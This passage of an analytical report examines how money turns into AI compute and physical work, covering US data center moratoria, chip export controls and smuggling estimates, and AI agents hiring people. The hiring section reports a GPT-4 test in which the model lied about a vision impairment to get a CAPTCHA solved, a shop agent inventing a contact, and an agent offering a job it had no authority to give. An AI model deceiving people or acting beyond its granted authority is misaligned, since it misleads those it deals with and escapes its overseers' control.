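| Data Center Watch, 2025 | Blocked or delayed by opposition | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch, first quarter of 2026 | Same | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, second quarter of 2026 | Same | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro, 2025 | Canceled after opposition | 25 | 4.7 GW |
| Relae, third quarter of 2026 | Canceled after opposition | 16 | $64 billion |
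| Industrial Info, starts planned for 2025–2027 | 132 canceled and 54 on hold | 186 | $97.7 billion |

Adding these figures together would count some projects twice. The dollar values reflect developers' plans, which include speculative projects, as the grid queues do. Several of the counts come from companies that sell information about project risk and benefit when the risk looks serious. Still, the different counts all show a sharp rise in cancellations.

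The canceled capacity is still modest. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) compares the 4.7 GW canceled in 2025 with a forecast that US data centers will need 106 GW by 2035. The 2025 cancellations equal about 4 percent of that need, but ten years of cancellations at that rate would remove nearly half of the needed capacity if nobody built the projects elsewhere.

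### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the Texas utility commission and the grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before approving any more. Each project had to disclose its owners, tax breaks, power and water use, and measures to protect its neighbors (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). An earlier state survey asked 377 data center firms about power and water, and only 28 answered (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*).

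The order covered data centers of every type and size in ERCOT's queue, which had reached 474 GW. But National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that it probably didn't apply to about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that generated all their own power. A developer with enough turbines to power its whole site could therefore proceed.

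On September 21, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop approving permits for data centers. In October, campaigners found that the agency had approved some anyway. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the agency then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system.

Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a stricter moratorium. The agency resumed normal reviews on November 16, eight weeks after his letter. The first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center at Starbase. La Nación's *Antes de que asuma Hinojosa* says companies are hurrying to get approvals before she takes office on January 19, 2027.

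ERCOT has answers from 93 percent of the 465 projects it surveyed for its continuing grid audit, and plans to report on December 10, a week before the utility commission discusses the results. By then, the order will have held up grid approvals for about four and a half months. The final delay could be shorter, because the commission let ERCOT keep processing applications during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Lauterbach, Whitehouse and colleagues at the law firm Gibson Dunn note that ERCOT postponed its first batch of studies without asking to move the April 2027 deadline for the results.

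Hinojosa wants her moratorium to last until the legislature passes new protections. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) lists union labor and an end to nondisclosure agreements among her demands. The regular legislative session ends on May 31, so the pause could last a little over four months, or much longer if lawmakers fail to agree. A University of Houston political scientist quoted by La Nación expects the moratorium to cover only new projects. Companies that already have permits would then have an advantage over those without them.

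### Moratorium bills in Maine and New York

Maine's legislature passed a bill in April 2026 to ban permits for data centers of 20 MW or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it didn't exempt an 82 MW project at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. *Gov. Mills Vetoes Maine Data Center Ban* (Mishler, 2026) reports that the $550 million project was expected to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The project would use the mill's existing grid connection and less water than the mill did, according to NEPM's *'Incredibly disappointed'* (2026).

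Local officials supported the data center project in Jay, Maine, and its developer made sure Governor Janet Mills knew. The developer asked for local letters of support to help her justify a veto, according to emails described in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'* (O'Connor, 2026). The bill's sponsor argued that Mills had protected one project at the expense of electricity customers across the state.

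New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium in June that also applies to data centers of 20 MW or more. The bill includes permanent rules too, which Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026) lists as separate electricity and water rates for data centers, community benefits paid for by developers, and 90 percent renewable energy by 2040.

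Governor Kathy Hochul instead signed a narrower executive order on July 14. It pauses state environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more until the state finishes an environmental study, which she expects to take about a year. A 40 MW site, enough for roughly 30,000 H100s, would fall under the bill's moratorium but not the order. National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* explains that the order also exempts some uses, such as medical care and education, and applications the state had already accepted as complete. The order does not affect local permits. Hochul has until the end of the year to decide on the bill.

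### A rezoning that failed in court

In Prince William County, Virginia, the developers QTS and Compass wanted to build the Digital Gateway, a data center complex on about 2,100 acres near the Manassas Civil War battlefield. Supporters expected large tax revenues, and many local landowners wanted to sell. Neighbors objected to the noise, the power lines and the damage to the historic landscape. After a hearing that lasted more than a day, the county board narrowly approved the rezoning in December 2023.

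A homeowners' association and several residents sued. In August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning because the county hadn't published its notices of the hearing on time. The expected revenue had helped win over the board, but it was irrelevant to that ruling. The developers appealed, but by then they had spent 20 months defending an approval they thought they had won.

### Whether payments win consent

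Communities receive little compared with what a data center costs. Kern reports that Abilene expects about $30 million a year from the Stargate campus, even after a tax abatement. Six of the campus's eight buildings, with an estimated 618 MW, had opened by September. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million per megawatt a year, owning and running that much capacity costs about $5 billion a year. The city's $30 million is less than 1 percent of that, and developers could afford to pay communities several times as much.

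Money most readily gets a project built where the town wants what the project brings. Jay, for example, had lost its mill, and the data center would replace some of the jobs and tax revenue.

In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data center. The developer sued, and the township settled the next month in return for about $14 million for local services, farmland preservation and other purposes. Construction soon began on the project, which Fortune values at $16 billion, more than a thousand times the settlement. The risk of losing in court probably influenced the township at least as much as the payment did.

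In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a planned data center called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the site city water. Supporters had forecast about $250 million in tax revenue over ten years, but many residents didn't want such a large user of water and power in a desert city.

Payments can also fail to reach the people who bear the costs. Abilene's sales tax revenue through May was 34 percent higher than a year earlier, while rents there have risen nearly 50 percent. This may benefit homeowners while forcing some tenants to move. Other objections have little to do with compensation. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *Maine Gov. Mills Ripped for Veto of Landmark AI Data Center Moratorium* complains of the "harmful industrialization of small-town communities", which a lower electricity bill would not prevent.

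A developer could try paying residents directly. Giving 5,000 households $10,000 a year would cost $50 million, or about 6 percent of the yearly cost of a cluster of 100,000 H100s. But any household that refused the money could still sue, and officials who took money for their votes would be committing a crime.

### Moving after a refusal

Tucson's vote led Project Blue's developer to change the design but didn't stop the project. The site was on county land and the county had already approved the project, so the developer switched to air cooling, which didn't need the city's water. Arizona's utility commission approved a power contract four months after the vote.

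Singapore's pause on new data centers pushed much more construction elsewhere. The government stopped approving them in 2019, when the industry was using about 7 percent of the country's electricity, and lifted the pause in January 2022. It then invited bids, judged them on energy efficiency and economic benefits, and in July 2023 chose four of more than 20 proposals, for about 80 MW. Meanwhile, developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, where data center capacity grew from around 10 MW in 2021 to several hundred by 2025. Singapore's limit therefore reduced construction in Singapore far more than in the region as a whole, though replacing the lost capacity took a few years.

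How long a move delays a project depends on when the developer is refused and where it goes next. Song and colleagues put the time from planning to connection at seven years in Virginia and two and a half in Dallas. A developer refused after two years in Virginia could start again in Dallas and finish after four and a half years, sooner than if Virginia had approved the project. If the refusal came after six years, the project would finish after eight and a half, a year and a half later than with approval. If the wait is the same in both places, moving delays the project by all the time already spent.

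Developers are trying to learn about opposition earlier. Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* describes Milldam, a consultancy that studies social media, local politics and reactions to past projects so that clients can avoid hostile areas.

None of the counts shows where a canceled project's money went next, so nobody can say exactly how much construction local refusals have prevented. The continued rise in the largest cloud companies' spending suggests that most of the money has gone elsewhere. Even so, Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports that Goldman Sachs expects only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity to come online. Martucci blames shortages of skilled labor and equipment as well as local opposition.

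Developers will find it harder to move projects if more places refuse them at the same time. According to Tom's Hardware, 30 statehouses have adopted rules on where data centers can go and what they can consume. In September 2026 even Loudoun County, at the center of northern Virginia's data center cluster, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline carried with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. If refusals spread, sites that already have permits and power should command a higher premium, which only the richest developers may be able to pay.

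## Export controls and chip smuggling

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which foreign buyers need a license for advanced chips, and buyers can't get one by offering more money. A Chinese AI company can't avoid these export controls by moving to another country either, because the rules apply based on its ownership, wherever it operates. China's largest technology companies have plenty of money, so what they have obtained despite the controls shows how far money can overcome a legal barrier.

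### Performance limits and licenses

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or higher need a license for China. Some weaker chips also need one if their performance per unit of chip area is high enough.

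Whether a sale needs a license also depends on the destination and the buyer. Before November 2026, BIS required licenses for sales to about 40 countries, and for sales anywhere to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The German subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore could not buy H100s in Berlin without a license, although a German company could. BIS restated this ownership test in May 2026. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let Chinese-owned firms abroad buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, though Trump administration officials disagree about whether the gap existed.

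Early controls covered chipmaking equipment and named companies such as Huawei. The table starts with the first limits on whole classes of AI chips.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licenses to sell the A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia designs versions with slower links between chips, which stay within the limits. |
| October 2023 | BIS stops considering link speed, so the new versions need licenses too. Nvidia designs the much weaker H20. |
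| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which would require licenses worldwide and cap most countries' purchases. |
| April–July 2025 | BIS requires licenses for the H20 and says it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule. It then allows H20 sales again, but China restricts imports. |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider H200 sales to China case by case. |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts renting to Chinese companies, requires licenses for more countries and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. |

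The Diffusion Rule would have limited most countries to roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027, with exemptions for close allies.

China legally imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. That is around $82,000 per H100-equivalent, more than the roughly $50,000 that smuggled H100s sold for in cases with a reported resale price. The comparison somewhat understates the H20's value, because the chip has fast memory and runs finished models better than its rating suggests.

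### Licensed sales of the H200

The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, so it needs a license for China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half the number shipped to US customers, chips had to be tested in the US, and those imported for testing faced a 25 percent tariff.

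The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimated that the cap would allow about one million H200s, half as many as Chinese companies had reportedly ordered. According to the Institute for Progress, another think tank, a million chips would provide about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year.

Actual sales were much slower. Nvidia received a license for a small number of H200s in February 2026. By May, US officials had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that Nvidia had not delivered any chips. The buyers held back after guidance from the Chinese government, which wants them to use domestic chips and reportedly worries about hidden vulnerabilities in American ones.

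Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 generation to China in the quarter to October 25. On November 17 it said it had stopped shipping them but didn't explain why. Reuters, cited by Financial Express, reported that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. The quarter's revenue can't account for all of them, since it would come to only $4,000 per chip. Either the count is wrong, or buyers ordered many of the chips in other quarters or through intermediaries. Either way, a buyer with money and an American license could still be waiting for Chinese permission.

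### How many chips smugglers delivered

Smuggling grew quickly after the 2023 rules. That year, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023) guessed that hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, controlled chips would enter China. Industry sources told Gregory Allen, who testified to Congress about the trade, that large-scale H100 smuggling was under way by early 2024. For 2024, CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

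Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power. Its 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It calculated the total in two ways and combined them. The first starts with indictments and news reports:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detected

Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. If authorities and journalists detected 25 percent of all smuggling, the total is 600,000. At a detection rate of 10 percent, it is 1.5 million, and at 80 percent, it is about 190,000. Epoch AI considers this range of detection rates plausible, which is the main reason its estimate is so uncertain.

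The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use these sellers. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first.

The agreement is encouraging, but the two methods aren't fully independent because both draw on some of the same reporting. If they share errors, averaging them makes the range too narrow. Two unproven allegations also account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list.

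Trade records provide a separate check on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs figures can differ for reasons other than smuggling, but if the whole gap were smuggled servers with the same mix of chips as in the largest US prosecution, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

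### Prices and prosecutions

Epoch AI finds that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case, a broker sold $180 million of servers for $230 million, a markup of 28 percent. In another, $50 million of servers sold for $103 million. By July 2026 black-market prices had doubled within a few months, according to a Financial Times report cited in Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).

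A rich buyer can afford the premiums on smuggled hardware. If a gigawatt data center costs $47 billion, including $32 billion for the racks, paying double for the racks would raise the total by 68 percent, to $79 billion. But finding enough smuggled racks for a site that large would be much harder than paying for them.

The table gives Epoch AI's chip counts for the main court cases of 2025 and 2026.

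| Case | Alleged quantity | Progress in court |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of the server maker Supermicro, US | About 80,000 chips in $2.5 billion of servers | Indicted in 2026; case continuing in late November |
| Hao Global, Texas | 1,776 H100s | Company and owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, California | About 1,600 H100s | Two people charged in August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s | Four people charged in November 2025 |
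| Two linked cases in Singapore | About 15,600 H100s, worth $390 million | Three people charged with fraud in February 2025 |

The indictment in the Supermicro case explicitly claims that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI's other large allegation concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Nvidia's records showed about 50,000 fewer chips at Megaspeed's sites than Megaspeed had imported, though Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing chips reached China.

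The legal risk falls mainly on intermediaries outside China, since selling these chips inside the country isn't illegal. The final buyer risks losing a shipment or ending up on a US trade blacklist. Until recently, the chance of detection was also low. In 2025 the US had eight export-control officers abroad to check where chips had gone, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The US expects to have 20 by the end of 2026, and could have 65 a year later if Congress funds them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia has also begun to require some foreign cloud companies to verify their chips' locations.

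### Renting chips outside China

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally use advanced chips legally if the chips stayed abroad. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a company selling computing capacity was outside its rules because it shipped nothing to the user. This left a large rental market open to them. King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 were available to rent.

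The Institute for Progress estimated in October that rented chips supplied 24 percent of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips 22 percent. It put the country's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews, so each route supplied roughly a million. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the rented share at about a fifth, down from its April estimate of more than a third, which used an older model. It says rented chips make up a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced AI models, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips.

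BIS released its rule on renting on November 16, and it took effect three days later. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said it wanted to align remote access with the controls on physical shipments. The rule requires a license to supply chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. A start-up adapting an existing model can do useful work with fewer, but the example training run of 347 million GPU-hours would take 758 H100s about 52 years.

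Foreign data centers that already serve Chinese customers above this limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). They must also check who owns their customers. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what appears in a social media feed. ChinaTalk notes that the rule doesn't yet cover data centers in the US, so a Chinese company can still rent computing power from one in Virginia.

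The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved entities.

Some data center operators reacted to the rule at once. A day after it took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, which supplies Alibaba, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land purchase. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company whose major customers include ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70 percent of its clients by mid-2027. Others may have to cut prices to replace their Chinese tenants, so American buyers could get more capacity for less money.

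The rule may exceed BIS's authority or go unenforced. BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which suggests some doubt about whether it already had that authority. The bill has passed the House but not the Senate (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, because about a week after the rule's release President Trump pressed Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang, a leading advocate of selling to China.

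### Chinese chips as a substitute

A company that can't get American chips can buy Chinese ones, but factories make far fewer. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million from US companies. At about 2.5 H100s per B300, Huawei's output would be 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire expects Huawei's computing output to fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027 as Nvidia grows faster.

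Memory is a major constraint for China. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has started producing HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. China can't easily fix this by spending more, because the US and its allies also restrict sales of the most advanced chipmaking equipment.

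Chinese chips are also weaker. Feith writes that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that Huawei's Ascend 950PR still lags the H100. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unreliable and poorly documented, which adds engineering work. Expansión reports that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips.

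Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, and a paper by researchers from Huawei and the start-up SiliconFlow reports that it ran the DeepSeek R1 model faster than an Nvidia-based system, according to China Digital Times' *As Export Controls Fuel Domestic Innovation, China’s AI Industry Closes Gap* (2025). Huawei has an obvious interest in that result. SemiAnalysis estimated that CloudMatrix delivers about 1.7 times the computing power of a 72-GPU Nvidia rack but draws nearly four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity to run less efficient chips, but this approach is still limited by how many chips Huawei can make.

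### Whether the controls bind or mainly add cost

People who think the controls mainly add cost point out that smuggled chips and computing rented abroad supplied nearly half of China's AI computing power in 2026. Chinese models trail American ones by only about six months, although ServerNews reports that the US has roughly 16 times as much computing power for training. If the computation needed for a given result halved every eight months, Chinese companies that relied on better algorithms alone to make up that difference would be 32 months behind. The much smaller actual gap suggests that they also learn from American models, use their chips unusually well, or both. Nvidia's Huang called the controls "a failure" in 2025 because Chinese rivals had improved, though Nvidia also wanted to sell more chips.

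Others reply that the barred companies would have bought far more if they could have. A shortage can limit how many experiments companies run or how many customers they serve, even if they still release good models. After the November rule, Tencent's president said its model training would slow, and Alibaba's chief executive warned that its shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Both companies are rich, so their shortages are good evidence that money alone isn't enough, although executives also have reason to blame regulators for delays.

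I find the evidence strongest that export controls limited the scale at which Chinese companies could get chips. The example training run needs 145,000 H100s, and enough chips had reached China by 2025 to carry it out four times over if they had all been in one cluster. But one seller described typical orders of only 200 to 300 chips, and no route supplied Chinese companies with anything close to what their American competitors could buy.

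The table compares the four routes.

| Route | How much | How late | Premium | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | About 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 | Over a year for large numbers of H100s; months for the B200 | Roughly 30 to 100 percent | Prosecution of intermediaries, lost shipments, blacklisting |
| Renting abroad | About 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 | Little delay before November 2026 | No reliable estimate | Losing access in February 2027 |
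| Licensed chips | $2.4 billion in one quarter of 2026 | About two years after the H200's launch | 25 percent tariff | Refusal by either government |
| Huawei chips | 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 | Over three years behind Nvidia | More electricity and engineering | Too few chips, unreliable software |

Trump has suggested that the US could allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A company that waited might be able to buy them legally, but its American competitors would have newer ones by then.

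Even among buyers barred by export controls, larger companies have better access to advanced chips. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiled advanced Nvidia chips, and they get priority for the best Chinese ones. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have no comparable reserves and need to keep releasing new models to raise money.

An AI agent working through an American company could buy the same chips in the US without an export license.

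## Hiring people to act in the physical world

After a company buys its chips, someone has to unload the servers, bolt them into racks and connect the cables. Robots do little of this work today, so a buyer, whether a person or an AI agent, usually has to hire people to get physical work done.

Hiring people may be the easiest way to turn money into physical action. Delivery firms, gig platforms such as TaskRabbit and freelance markets such as Upwork take orders online, and a worker can often start the same day. Moving a parcel across town doesn't require a grid study or zoning vote. The buyer can pay for an hour of work and order more if it goes well. Contractors also bring their own tools, insurance and licenses, which might take the buyer months to get. An AI agent can also place small orders through a person's or company's account.

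At $25 an hour, $1 million buys 40,000 hours of work. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the money covers 20 worker-years, or about 15 if payroll taxes, insurance and platform fees add 30 percent. Without those extras, the buyer could employ 20 people for a year or 5,000 people for one eight-hour day. In most large cities, the buyer could hire the 20 within weeks. Hiring 5,000 at a few days' notice would be much harder, because someone would have to find them, brief them and get them to the right places.

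### AI systems as employers

The best-known case of an AI system hiring someone is from early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4. Outside researchers tested whether the model could get a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. The episode is stronger evidence of a model's ability to deceive than of its ability to hire, because the task was tiny and a researcher carried out the model's instructions on the website.

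In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the stock and prices, and emailed Andon Labs when it needed someone to fill the shelves. Andon Labs had arranged this labor in advance, so the model didn't have to find anyone. Anthropic reports that the shop lost money, partly because the model sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to customers who pressed for them. The model also invented a restocking contact called Sarah. When an employee said there was no such person, the model threatened to find another restocking service.

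Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used newer models and had vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Better tools and stricter procedures largely eliminated loss-making weeks. People still delivered and stocked the goods, and the agent had to check with a person before each purchase. After a report of shoplifting, the agent offered a member of staff $10 an hour to become its security officer. A colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone and that the wage was well below California's minimum.

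Andon Labs tested real hiring in 2026 by giving an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a payment card and instructions to open a profitable shop in San Francisco. Luna had job advertisements online within five minutes, according to The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?*. It interviewed about 20 candidates by video call with its camera off, offered jobs to about half of them, and hired two. It also found painters, briefed them by phone and paid them, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Its mistakes at this stage were minor, such as selecting Afghanistan from a menu while looking for a painter on TaskRabbit.

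People handled the steps that required legal standing. Andon Labs' founders signed the three-year lease, at $7,500 a month, and helped with permits. The lab is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, so Luna never had to persuade anyone to rely on software for their wages.

Luna was much worse at managing people than at finding them. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts while Luna lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Luna recommended dismissal only after the lab told it to look for the policy, and people at the lab reviewed and carried out the decision. In July, running on a newer model, Luna recorded "no issue" when an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late.

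Luna also approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna posted one employee's salary in a public channel and offered another an advance through a payment account it didn't have. By then it had three employees and had lost $62,000 in four months. One employee said, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." A reporter who visited in September found no customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

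Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs also has a café, where an agent advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made job offers. These are only a few hires, and the novelty may have attracted applicants, but the hires suggest that an agent backed by a company can already recruit people for ordinary jobs about as fast as a human manager.

### Marketplaces where agents hire people

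RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents search for workers, post tasks and pay for them through software. Its founder claims on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page that the site had 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks. Even if both figures are right, revenue was only 4 cents per user a month.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks listed on February 20. The tasks had places for 12,049 workers, at a median price of $25 per worker, and had attracted 50,953 applications. Only 295 places, or 2.4 percent, had been filled, though another part of the study gives the fill rate as 0.8 percent. With about 170 applications for each of the 295 filled places, the site had many willing workers but very few employers who completed a hire.

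Some people worked without being paid. One of the study's authors applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, did it and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application. A journalist who spent two days looking for work on the site also earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

It is also unclear how many of the employers were AI agents. About a third of the listings in February came through channels designed for software, but people can use these too. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from the end of May, nearly all of them on RentAHuman. Only 72 were labeled as coming from an agent or bot, and nobody had verified the labels. Almost half of the listings were for physical action, but requesters had already canceled more than half of all 779. Two rival marketplaces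 were nearly empty.

These sites are therefore weak evidence about what an agent with a large budget could do. It would probably get better results from an ordinary courier or temp agency, which has reliable workers and doesn't need to know that its customer is software.

### Whether higher pay attracts more workers

An employer who needs many workers quickly would normally offer more money. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, measured how well this works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks such as labeling images. They used a large set of task listings and data from five experiments that had randomized pay to estimate the elasticity of labor supply when a single employer raises its pay and others don't. Both methods gave an elasticity of around 0.1, meaning that 10% higher pay attracts about 1% more labor.

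If the elasticity η stays constant, the effect of a change in the wage *w* on the amount of labor *L* is

L₂/L₁ = (w₂/w₁)^η

In one experiment, researchers offered workers between 5 and 15 cents per image. If the elasticity of labor supply (η) is 0.1, tripling the pay from 5 to 15 cents would attract only 12 percent more labor (3^0.1 ≈ 1.12).

This figure is unusually low. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) reviewed 73 studies of many kinds of work and found a median elasticity of 1.9. It also cites a study in which the elasticity was 1 to 2 in the short run but 4 to 6 in the long run, because workers need time to change jobs. The table shows how much an employer would have to raise pay at each elasticity.

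| Elasticity | Raise needed for 10 percent more labor | Raise needed for twice as much labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Mechanical Turk) | 159 percent | About 1,000 times the original pay |
| 1.9 (median of 73 studies) | 5 percent | 44 percent |
| 5 (middle of the long-run range) | 2 percent | 15 percent |

Nobody has tested anything close to a thousandfold raise, so that figure shows only that pay on Mechanical Turk has little effect on how much labor one employer gets. Uber drivers are probably a better guide to physical errands. In an experiment that raised some drivers' earnings for a week, each 1 percent increase reduced quitting by about 2 percent. Researchers often double this figure to approximate the elasticity of labor supply, which would give about 4.

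Hiring more people can cost more than the table suggests, because existing workers may expect the same raise. Suppose an employer has 20 workers at $25 an hour and wants 40. With an elasticity of 1.9, it has to pay all 40 about $36 an hour, so its payroll rises from $500 to $1,440 an hour. That $940 increase works out to $47 an hour for each new worker, nearly twice the original wage.

By this measure, labor can be less liquid than memory chips. In the invented memory-chip example, a buyer with 1 percent of the market faced an elasticity of about 32. An employer with a far smaller share of the labor market can face an elasticity of 2. Chips of the same model are interchangeable, but jobs differ in location, hours and how pleasant they are, and most workers never see most job offers.

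These elasticities measure only the effect of pay. An employer can also advertise more widely, recruit in several cities or use agencies that already have workers. A rich employer can therefore hire thousands of people even if the elasticity is 0.1, but raising the pay on the same listing is a poor way to do it. At that elasticity, a patient employer can also pay very little, since halving the pay would lose it only 7 percent of its labor.

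### Electricians and line workers

Nearly anyone can deliver a parcel or photograph a building, so an employer who offers slightly higher pay can draw on a very large pool of workers. But data centers need electricians to wire them and line workers to build their power lines. In the US, both trades usually require an apprenticeship of about four years, and most states also license electricians. Most people who start training in late 2026 because wages are high won't qualify until around 2030.

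Until then, higher pay can bring some people out of retirement, persuade others to work overtime and attract crews from other regions. Beyond that, it mostly moves workers from one project to another. The labor shortages Martucci describes threaten even prominent projects backed by large technology companies, which can presumably pay more than most employers.

Developers have good reason to pay more for scarce workers. As an illustration, suppose a developer doubles pay from $50 to $100 an hour to hire 1,000 electricians for a 2,000-hour year. The raise costs $100 million. At Newkirk and colleagues' rental rate, leaving a cluster of 100,000 H100s idle forgoes about $175 million a month, so the raise is worthwhile if it gets the cluster running about 17 days sooner. Other builders would then wait longer for electricians. Binder expects that investors would similarly outbid everyone else for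 construction workers if AI made robot factories highly profitable.

AI could help each electrician get more done, as Davidson and Hadshar assume in their tenfold estimate for AI-directed labor. An experienced electrician might supervise more helpers, and factories could preassemble more of the wiring. But a helper who follows an AI system's instructions still has no license, and an inspector can refuse to approve the work. A private employer also can't draft workers or order them to change jobs, as a government can in wartime.

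### Checking work from a distance

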